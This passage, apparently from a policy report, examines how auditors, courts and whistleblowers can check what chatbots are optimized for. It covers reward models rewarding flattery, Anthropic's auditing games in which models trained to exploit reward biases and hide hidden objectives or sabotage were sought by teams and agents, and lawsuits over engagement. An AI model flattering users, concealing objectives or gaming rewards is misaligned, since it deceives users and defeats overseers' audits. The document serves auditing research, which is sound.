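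The two versions have to be alike in everything else. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions therefore came from the rewriter, so its style couldn't explain a difference in scores. Length needs particular care because adding a compliment makes an answer longer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that longer answers got higher sycophancy scores in six of seven categories. The plain version should therefore get a neutral sentence as long as the compliment.

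Bharadwaj and colleagues ran their pairs through four reward models, which preferred flattering answers about as often as people did. Three general-purpose AI models acting as graders picked the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half. These graders are old now, but a company that replaces human graders with AI ones could still reward flattery without intending to. The auditor should run the same pairs through the company's AI graders, using the instructions the company actually gives them. Newer models may do better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all five reward models in its tests favoured agreement with the user, but the preference was much weaker in the four newer models than in the old one.

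After a bad result, a company might correct only the feature that the auditor tested. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that the model can then learn to exploit a related feature instead, so the auditor should repeat the whole set of tests after any fix.

If the reward model doesn't favour a behaviour that the chatbot shows, the cause is probably somewhere else in training. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before their reward model scored them, yet the chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on. A low score from a reward model for closing questions doesn't clear a company either, since Meta's Love model apparently gave them low scores.

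### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Reading records and testing reward models both depend on the company handing over the right files. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could instead discover a model's objective by investigating the model itself. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it.

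The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model through an API.

This suggests that access to weights and data helps, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The training data was also unusually informative because it included documents describing the preferences that the model went on to exploit. A company that trains a model to increase return visits is unlikely to have training documents that describe that goal.

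People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. In July 2025 it reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that one agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of those tests measured the intended behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours and then trained not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had the model continue many pieces of plain text outside the chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less effective. One that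 was meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent spent effort investigating them.

The best tools required control over the raw text that goes into the model, which chatbot apps normally don't allow, so these results don't mean that prompting through an app is enough. The agent also had no access to training data, so the experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

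The planted behaviours included flattery and a hidden goal of making users emotionally attached. The agent reliably found both by chatting, since they appear in ordinary answers. It rarely found another behaviour, in which the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found that behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two such models. A chatbot that flattered only customers who were about to cancel might be just as hard to catch by chatting.

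An auditor also needs to know how often a method flags a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which a person worked with an auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The task was easier because Anthropic had not trained the three models to hide what they were doing.

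### Planted objectives and real ones

A planted objective may be easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that brief, narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can often interpret. A real company's preferences may instead build up over many updates and slightly affect almost every answer.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Ordinary post-training relies on example answers and scores, so the easy group is probably a poor guide to commercial chatbots. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found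 that an agent was much more successful with models that put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). A chatbot whose reward slightly favoured return visits might have no bias that it could put into words.

In other ways, a real company's target should be easier to find. The researchers trained their models to hide the behaviour, which a company may have no reason to do. Real companies also have staff who write memos and argue about weights, which could give auditors evidence of the target.

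A company can optimize a model for a target that the model itself doesn't represent. If a company trains a chatbot only on the choices of users who came back, the chatbot may learn to flatter users without learning anything about retention. The best evidence of the target would then be the line of code that filtered the data. Training records are therefore better evidence for claims about optimization than the model's weights, even though much of the research has focused on models.

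### Which level of assurance the claim needs

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can provide. They designed the levels for safety and security, so the third column below extends them to claims about training.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor could conclude about a training claim | Rough cost |
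|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system through an API, and written statements from the company, for weeks to a few months | Nothing obvious contradicts it | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, parts of the training data, decision records and interviews, for months | It holds for the releases and records examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models and training data, detailed logs and any relevant staff member, for years | No major training run contradicts it | Several million dollars a year |
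| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | The same, even if the company tries hard to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit is not enough to check a claim about what a model was optimized for, because auditors at that level largely accept what the company tells them about its training instead of testing it.

AAL-2 could be enough for a claim about one released model if the auditor can examine every training run behind it and the complete list of rewards. But OpenAI's pledge, in the precise form worked out earlier, is that since January 2026, no reward signal for ChatGPT has given credit for more minutes of use. An auditor who checks only a sample of training runs could easily miss rare exceptions to such a broad claim. If 2 of 200 runs used such a reward, a random sample of 40 would miss both 64% of the time. Checking the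 part of the claim about reward signals therefore requires something close to AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment. They were unsure about the higher levels, but suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 if investment began soon. On that timetable, companies cannot yet get the audits needed to support their broadest claims.

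AAL-4 would be excessive for most disputes about engagement. It guards against hidden training runs and hardware tampering, but a company could conceal an engagement target much more easily by giving a reward signal a vague name.

### What cryptography can prove

Cryptography could let companies prove certain facts about training without revealing their trade secrets.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. To use one, the company first publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of a secret file. If the file later changes, it no longer matches. The company then expresses a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications, *C*, and proves that it has a secret input *w* for which

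*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

Here *x* and *y* are public. If *x* is a question, *w* the model's weights and *y* the answer, the proof can show that the committed model produced that answer. For training, *w* could include the preference data and reward settings, and *y* could be the fingerprint of the finished model. The company could then prove that it used a reward formula with zero weight on session length, without revealing the formula's other weights.

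Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that most research has dealt with proving single answers. Researchers have proved training for some smaller systems, such as the image-recognition model MobileNet v2. Large language models are much harder. A method that needs substantially less computation than a full proof still takes 22.1 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B, a small, old model. At that speed, a 300-token answer takes nearly two hours.

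A chatbot writes a great many answers during post-training. Meta's Love experiment ran for about 10,000 steps. If each step used 128 questions, with four answers to each, the chatbot wrote about 5 million answers. At 300 tokens each, producing them one after another by this method would take about a thousand years, not counting the time needed to prove the training itself.

Checking a random sample of answers takes far less work than checking every answer, and it could give an auditor good statistical evidence that users are getting the same model the auditor examined.

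Secure hardware is another cheaper option. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program where the machine's owner can't see or alter it, then signs a statement identifying the program. The auditor has to trust the chip's design and maker. Enclaves would suit the matched-pair test well, since the company could keep its reward model secret from the auditor while the auditor kept the test pairs secret from the company. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this kind of two-sided evaluation on Nvidia H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

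Even a perfect proof covers only the computation. Meta could have proved that it trained its chatbot on three signals weighted 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 without revealing that it chose the third partly because that signal predicted retention. A proof about a file of graders' choices can't show what the graders were told to reward, or whether, before the company took the file's fingerprint, someone removed the users who never came back. An auditor can rely on the proof to rule out a swapped file or a secretly altered weight, but still has to question the people who chose the reward.

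## Using court discovery and compulsory orders

A court can make the people who chose a reward signal answer questions under oath, even if their company would refuse an audit. In a US lawsuit, this happens during discovery, when each side can require the other to hand over documents and testify. Discovery has produced some of the best public evidence of what social media companies were trying to increase, and dozens of pending suits could produce similar evidence about chatbots.

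### From complaint to public document

Courts differ in the details, but a federal case usually goes through these steps:

1. The complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the company would then have broken the law.
2. Both sides preserve their records. A company has to start doing so once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which often means switching off automatic deletion.
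3. The plaintiff requests documents. The requests have to be relevant to the case and worth the cost of answering.
4. Lawyers question witnesses under oath in recorded sessions called depositions. They can pick particular people, or list topics and make the company prepare someone to speak for it.
5. A protective order, which judges usually sign early on, lets the company mark documents as confidential. Only the lawyers, their experts and the court can then read them.
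6. Some documents become public because a lawyer files them with a motion or shows them at trial. If the judge has sealed a filing, a newspaper can ask to have it unsealed.

Plaintiffs need facts about a company before a court will help them get more, so at first they have to rely on outside tests, leaks and the company's own posts. They also need a legal theory that the judge accepts. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff may never see any of OpenAI's internal documents.

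The legal theory also affects which documents are relevant. Someone who sues over a death has to argue that a company's usage goals are connected to how the product caused it. If a state sued OpenAI for deception over the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", any goal for time spent would be directly relevant.

Disputes over preserving evidence can last for years. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times won an order in May 2025 requiring the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In July 2026 the Times and other news organizations asked the judge to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for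 their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are allegations, not court findings. Even if the news organizations prove the deletion, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost electronic records were unfavourable to OpenAI only if the company meant to keep them from the other side.

### What to request for an optimization claim

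A plaintiff testing a claim like OpenAI's should ask for the records an auditor would want, plus some that only a court is likely to obtain.

| Request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Team goals, plans and forecasts for time spent or return visits, and what managers did when teams missed them | Whether a "forecast" worked as a goal |
| Performance reviews and bonus criteria for the people who approve launches | What the company rewarded its staff for |
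| The launch memo and full A/B test results for each major version | Which metric won when two conflicted |
| Each reward signal, with its source, weight, dates and the reasons for choosing it | A target with a neutral name |
| Drafts of the public statement, and messages about it | What staff believed when the company published it |
| Internal evaluations of break reminders and time limits | Whether the company wanted them to work |
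| The definitions and raw data behind usage dashboards | Whether an expert gets the same numbers |

Discovery requests work better when they specify which documents are wanted. A request for "all documents about engagement" will bring an objection about cost, and possibly millions of pages. A lawyer might instead request, for every model that became ChatGPT's default since January 2025, the memo recommending the launch, the attached test results, and the messages its approvers sent about it in the two weeks before. OpenAI could find these quickly and would struggle to call the request a burden. Lawyers can also use press reports to request documents by name, such as the October 2025 "Code Orange" memo.

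The plaintiff can also write out a statement and require the company to admit or deny it. The statement needs to be precise, like the version of OpenAI's pledge worked out earlier, because a competent lawyer will find a reading of a vague one that the company can deny. Outside court, the company could decline to confirm the statement. In a federal lawsuit, silence for 30 days normally counts as an admission, and a company that denies something the plaintiff later proves may have to pay the cost of proving it.

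### Meta and time spent

In February 2026, a lawyer questioned Mark Zuckerberg in front of a Los Angeles jury about a denial much like OpenAI's. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was a 20-year-old who said that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their design had made her use them compulsively and harmed her mental health. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, reminded Zuckerberg that he had told Congress he didn't give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend", according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026).

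Lanier then showed the jury an email that seemed to show the opposite. Zuckerberg wrote it in 2015 and stated a goal of increasing users' time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. This is probably why accounts differ on whether the email dates from 2015 or 2016.

This is direct evidence of a time-spent goal, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg misled Congress. He first testified there in 2018, and he spoke in the present tense. He told the jury that Meta had such goals early on, and that "at some point" he decided he didn't want teams to have them and focused on utility and value instead.

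Several older documents fit that account. In November 2016 an employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent", according to exhibits described by West Hawaii Today (2024) from a Tennessee case. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reported that most of the Los Angeles documents that focused on time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. In early 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook had cut the time people spent there. Lanier showed other documents with goals for the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which officially requires users to be 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

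Two documents from 2022 are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's testimony. One set out "milestones" in which average daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. KVIA reported that Zuckerberg denied these were goals and called the increase "something we expect to see" if the company did its job well. According to Quartz, he also told the court that he strongly disagreed with any suggestion that his testimony to Congress was inaccurate. The 46-minute figure is compatible with his account unless managers treated falling short of it as missing a goal.

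The other document was a performance review in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described his primary goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens", according to California Insider. I think this is the strongest of the documents because it was written after the period in which Meta is supposed to have dropped such goals, and it concerns how the company judged the person running the product. Zuckerberg could still reply that Mosseri chose the measure himself, or that one executive's review isn't a target for a team. The full review, and any bonus that depended on it, would probably settle the point.

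Zuckerberg also defended the measurement, calling time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable. If something is valuable, he said, people will do it more. OpenAI makes the same argument for return visits. Lanier asked whether people also do things more when they are addicted, and Zuckerberg said that this "can be true" but that he didn't think it applied here. Resolving that disagreement would take records in which Meta compared minutes of use with users' own reports of whether the time was worthwhile, rather than more figures on time spent.

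### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On March 25, 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found, though not unanimously, that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms. According to Crowell's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), jurors awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation ($2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube) and another $3 million in punitive damages for malicious, fraudulent and oppressive conduct. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google denied that their apps' design had caused her problems, and pointed to a difficult home life that began before she used them.

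The plaintiff had to prove that Meta addicted its users in a way the law recognizes and that this harmed her, the law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal (2026), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*. He said that there was ample evidence that Meta sought engagement, and that this wasn't in dispute. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether Zuckerberg told Congress the truth, or whether a milestone is a goal. It could have accepted everything he said about goals and still found the design negligent, or disbelieved him and still found for Meta if it thought Instagram hadn't caused the harm.

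The verdict is therefore poor evidence about any particular statement, but the exhibits are better and would be just as informative if Meta had won.

### New Mexico's two cases about false statements

New Mexico's cases are more relevant to outsiders checking a company's claims, because jurors had to decide whether Meta had misled people.

The state sued in December 2023, after investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. Meta was accused of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about effects on children's mental health (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg’s social media products are harmful for children*). The penalty was $375 million,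 which amounts to 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. A judge added $567 million in August. Meta said it works hard to keep people safe and would appeal the verdict.

The state's lawyers argued that Meta had built its algorithms to keep young people online while knowing the risks. But the verdict concerned Meta's statements about safety, so it doesn't establish that any denial about engagement was false.

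The second case was about privacy and content moderation on Facebook. In September 2026 the jury found that Meta had lied willfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that the jury had considered 34, so it apparently didn't accept everything on the state's list. The statements spanned more than 11 years, and many came from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's second-in-command. The judge, Francis Mathew, found that Facebook had continued making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026).

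The state could refute one of these promises by counting the apps Facebook had told users about. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data. According to the judge's order, it told them about two apps out of thousands. The order also quotes a private email in which Zuckerberg discussed a change to privacy settings: "Give them a chance to change their privacy settings but obviously don't encourage it."

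The size of the penalty comes from how the jury tallied violations. On certain counts it found 2.1 million, accepting the argument that Meta had deceived the state's entire population, including people who didn't use Facebook. At $5,000 per violation, one false sentence could cost $10.5 billion. In total, the jury found about 43.9 million violations, for a maximum penalty of nearly $219.5 billion. In October the judge reduced this to $25 billion, which is about $570 per violation and about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue.

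Meta had argued for no more than about $3.45 billion. Its lawyer said the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and that a huge fine would be unconstitutional. Meta has said it will appeal the September verdict, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take three or four years. Interest accrues in the meantime at 15% a year, or around $10 million a day. Judge Mathew has put off deciding whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

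If the appeals court upholds the method of counting, one specific, false sentence about what a chatbot is optimized for could cost a company more than most product liability suits. Companies may respond by checking such sentences carefully before publishing them, or by not publishing any.

### TikTok's time-limit tool

In 2024 a mistake by Kentucky's attorney general revealed how TikTok had judged one of its own safety features. Kentucky and 13 other states had investigated the company for two years, using subpoenas to obtain internal messages and studies, which TikTok supplied under a confidentiality order. When Kentucky sued in October, it blacked out the confidential passages in the public complaint, but the text was still there underneath. A Kentucky public radio reporter told Connecticut Public (2024) that she had copied it into a new document.

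TikTok's screen-time tool reminded teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In a test, it reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 (1.4%), according to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024). An outsider with a group of volunteers could have measured that effect, but no outside test could have shown what was in the passages that Kentucky meant to hide. TikTok judged the tool's success by three metrics, and less screen time wasn't one of them. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The company had also planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, according to KSL's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

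If Kentucky describes the documents fairly, TikTok used time spent as a guardrail metric for this launch, which protected usage of the app. The company might have had an innocent reason, since an unexpectedly large effect on any metric can mean something is broken. But then we'd also expect it to revisit a tool that had almost no effect, and Kentucky says TikTok never tried to make the tool more effective.

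The same complaint shows why readers should separate a company's data from the lawyers' interpretation of it. Reports that a user can become addicted in under 35 minutes come from a calculation in the complaint. The state says TikTok knows it takes 260 videos to hook an average user, and multiplies that by 8 seconds, the length of the shortest videos, to get about 35 minutes. With 30-second videos, the total would be more than two hours. The 260 figure is TikTok's internal number, but "hook" may be the state's word.

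According to KAZU (2024), TikTok condemned NPR for reporting information under seal and said the complaint took outdated documents out of context. The court then sealed the complaint. If Kentucky had redacted the complaint properly, the public might still not know how TikTok measured success.

### The suits against OpenAI

No suit against an AI company has yet produced anything comparable about engagement, though many now make allegations about it. OpenAI faced thirteen new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. With Florida's suit from June, nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

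The new state suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds. The states cite the models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to increase engagement and build dependency. They use engagement to help explain OpenAI's motives, but they could win without proving that anyone had a goal for it. They still have good reason to ask for usage goals and launch records, which a judge would probably find relevant.

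Families and users have brought the private suits. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. In their amended complaint, they accuse OpenAI of loosening its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. OpenAI had earlier instructed the model to refuse such conversations, but from May 2024 it instructed the model to stay in them. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

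The rule change is a good example of a decision that outsiders can explain only with internal documents. A company might keep a chatbot in the conversation to protect its usage figures, or because a suicidal person who is suddenly cut off could be worse off. The published rule would read the same either way, so outsiders need the drafts, the messages about them, and any test that compared the two versions.

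Newer suits make similar claims. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more in October, after a dozen earlier ones. California has combined many of the earlier cases into a single coordinated proceeding so that one judge can handle the documents they share. In November, another plaintiff alleged that ChatGPT had fed a North Carolina woman's delusions and helped her plan her husband's murder, and that OpenAI puts engagement before safety, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. These allegations are not evidence of what OpenAI optimizes for until documents or testimony support them.

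The New York Times case suggests what such documents might look like. A memorandum unsealed in September 2026 quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing internally that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were already "largely substitutive", as Katz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. The case is about copyright, and these messages do not discuss engagement. But Turley also declared the "Code Orange" over user numbers, and he evidently writes candidly to colleagues.

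In late 2025, the judge in the Times case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An expert could use a sample that large to measure how often each version of ChatGPT ended its answers with an offer to continue. But the protective order limits use of the conversations to the copyright dispute, so a plaintiff in an engagement case would need to make a separate request and overcome the same privacy objections.

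### Orders that don't need a lawsuit

Regulators can compel answers before they sue, so they can gather evidence without first having enough to support a lawsuit. State attorneys general do this with subpoenas, as they did with TikTok. The 42 states investigating OpenAI have asked for its documents on engagement, retention and sycophancy, so they may already have much of what the table above lists.

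The FTC has a broader power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can order companies to answer questions under oath for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Character.AI's owner, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm before and after launch.

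These questions are close to the ones needed for this kind of check, and seven companies answering the same set would allow comparisons that no single lawsuit can. But the orders don't appear to have led to a public report yet. The FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would come out in mid-2029. The 2024 report also mostly described what "some" or "most" companies did without naming them. Such a report can show that an industry uses engagement targets, but it can't confirm or refute a particular company's statement. The FTC would have to bring a case, or Congress would have to ask for the answers, to do that.

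### Delay and cost

Even successful cases took more than two years to produce results.

| Case | Filed | Result | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley's suit against Meta and YouTube | July 2023 | Verdict, March 2026 | 32 |
| New Mexico's child safety case against Meta | December 2023 | Verdict, March 2026 | 27 |
| The states' federal case against Meta | October 2023 | Settlement during trial, August 2026 | 34 |
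| The New York Times' suit against OpenAI | December 2023 | Internal messages unsealed, September 2026 | 33 |

If the state suits of October 2026 move at the same speed, they will produce results between January and August 2029. OpenAI will have replaced its current models many times by then. Discovery is therefore better for learning how a company makes decisions than for checking the product people are using now. It can also fall behind schedule. In August 2026, the lawyers in Los Angeles were still arguing over whether to combine the second and third test trials from thousands of similar suits, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

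Reading the documents is expensive. In a hypothetical case where a company hands over 3 million documents and reviewers each read 50 an hour, reading them all once would take 60,000 hours and cost $3 million at $50 an hour. AI can now do much of the first reading for far less, but experts, depositions and a trial cost more. An award of $6 million might not cover all this for a single plaintiff, and Kaley's case made financial sense mainly as a test for thousands of others.

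Plaintiffs also lose privacy, because defendants can use discovery to demand information from them. Meta's lawyers used years of Kaley's medical records against her. In *Raine*, OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of the people who attended their son's memorial. Someone whose only complaint is that a company lied about its metrics may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the loss of privacy, which is a reason to leave such cases to states.

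### Secrecy and settlement

Most documents in a lawsuit never reach the public, because lawyers file only the ones they need. A plaintiff who wants others to see the evidence can ask for a protective order that allows sharing documents with regulators and with lawyers in similar cases. They can also attach important records to motions instead of saving them for a trial that may never happen. Finally, they can refuse a settlement that requires them to destroy what they found, though it is hard to ask an injured person to turn down money to preserve evidence.

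A settlement can quickly close off evidence, as happened in the states' federal case against Meta. A judge had mostly rejected Meta's attempt to end the case without a trial. Fortune reported that on August 25, 2026, a lawyer for the states questioned Mosseri about how few young users had turned on an Instagram feature that encourages breaks, and that Mosseri objected to the emphasis on those numbers. Meta settled the next day, less than ten days into a trial the court had expected to last through October.

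*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta must pay $12 billion under the agreement, and around $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar obligations. The figure of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The terms include daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the terms as a new industry standard that builds on the company's earlier work for teenagers.

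Users may gain more from those limits than from a verdict on whether Meta once had a goal for time spent, but the exchange is less favourable for someone checking the company's statements. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, which is more than any outsider has had. But the auditor's recommendations aren't binding, and the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. An earlier suit against Character.AI, brought by a mother over her son's death, also settled before a trial could show how the app's makers measured success. A federal judge let most of it go ahead in May 2025, and the company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

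### Documents that adversaries choose

Each side in a lawsuit selects evidence. The company decides which of its files fall under a discovery request, and the plaintiff's lawyers decide which of those to present.

A court can check a company's selection by having a sample of the documents it didn't hand over reviewed. Suppose a company searches a million documents and hands over 50,000, of which 38,000 are relevant. An independent reviewer reads a random 1,500 of the other 950,000 and finds 3 relevant ones, or 0.2%. This suggests that the company missed about 1,900 relevant documents and found roughly 95% of the total. Because the sample contained only 3 relevant documents, the true share could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The check protects against careless searching and crude concealment, but it can't show whether a crucial memo is missing. It also doesn't cover documents that the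 company withholds because they contain legal advice.

To correct for the plaintiff's selection of evidence, a reader needs to know how many documents the lawyers had to choose from. When the states' complaint against Meta became public in 2023, the company said the complaint used "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to CBS News. That is true of almost any complaint, since lawyers don't quote messages that hurt their case.

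Suppose that a company has no goal for how much time people spend using its product, but that one in a million of its internal messages sounds as if it did, because someone was joking, exaggerating or arguing for a goal that managers rejected. Among 5 million messages, about five would sound this way, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A plaintiff who produces one such message has therefore given almost no evidence that the company had the goal.

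The same reasoning makes some documents much more valuable. The head of a product has perhaps one performance review a year. If a company without such a goal would mention time spent as a measure of success in 5% of those reviews, the chance of finding at least one such mention in five reviews is about 23%. Finding one could therefore multiply the odds that the company had the goal by as much as four. Approved plans, bonus criteria and launch memos are also valuable because a company produces only a few of them and acts on them. A reader who has the complete set doesn't need to trust either side's choice of quotations.

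## Using whistleblowers and leaked documents

Employees can reveal a company's targets while the company is still using them, years before a court would. Before Frances Haugen left her job as a product manager at Facebook in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, the SEC and Congress that year. Some showed what Facebook had been trying to increase since a 2018 change to its feed.

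### The 2018 feed change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passively watching videos. He presented this as a sacrifice for users' wellbeing and said he expected time spent to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used the leaked papers to describe how the company measured these interactions. It gave each one a number of points:

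| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| A like | 1 |
| An emoji reaction, a reshare without text, or a reply to an invitation | 5 |
| A significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that emoji reactions counted for more than likes because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had had a greater emotional impact.

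A post could therefore score well by starting an argument. Before multipliers, a holiday photo with 200 likes earns 200 points. A political post with 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 long comments earns 10 + 100 + 300 = 410 points from a fifth as many interactions.

The papers also revealed a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. In tests in August 2018, the new system reduced time spent, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but it also slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people who used Facebook each day. The change therefore helped to keep people coming back even though his statement about time was true. OpenAI's pledge about time spent would also allow changes that keep people coming back.

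Staff soon saw problems. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and blamed the new algorithm. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and proposed giving less weight to posts likely to pass through long chains of resharing.

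Facebook made that change for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to a test, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the interaction score). Facebook was using the score as a guardrail metric to protect the product that was causing the problem. But it had accepted the trade-off for two important subjects, so the memo doesn't show that Facebook always put engagement first.

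### Why the documents mattered more than Haugen's testimony

Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had told senators more than six times that she hadn't worked on the subject they were asking about. These were reasonable objections to her as a witness, but they did not apply to a memo by Stepanov, who had personally briefed Zuckerberg.

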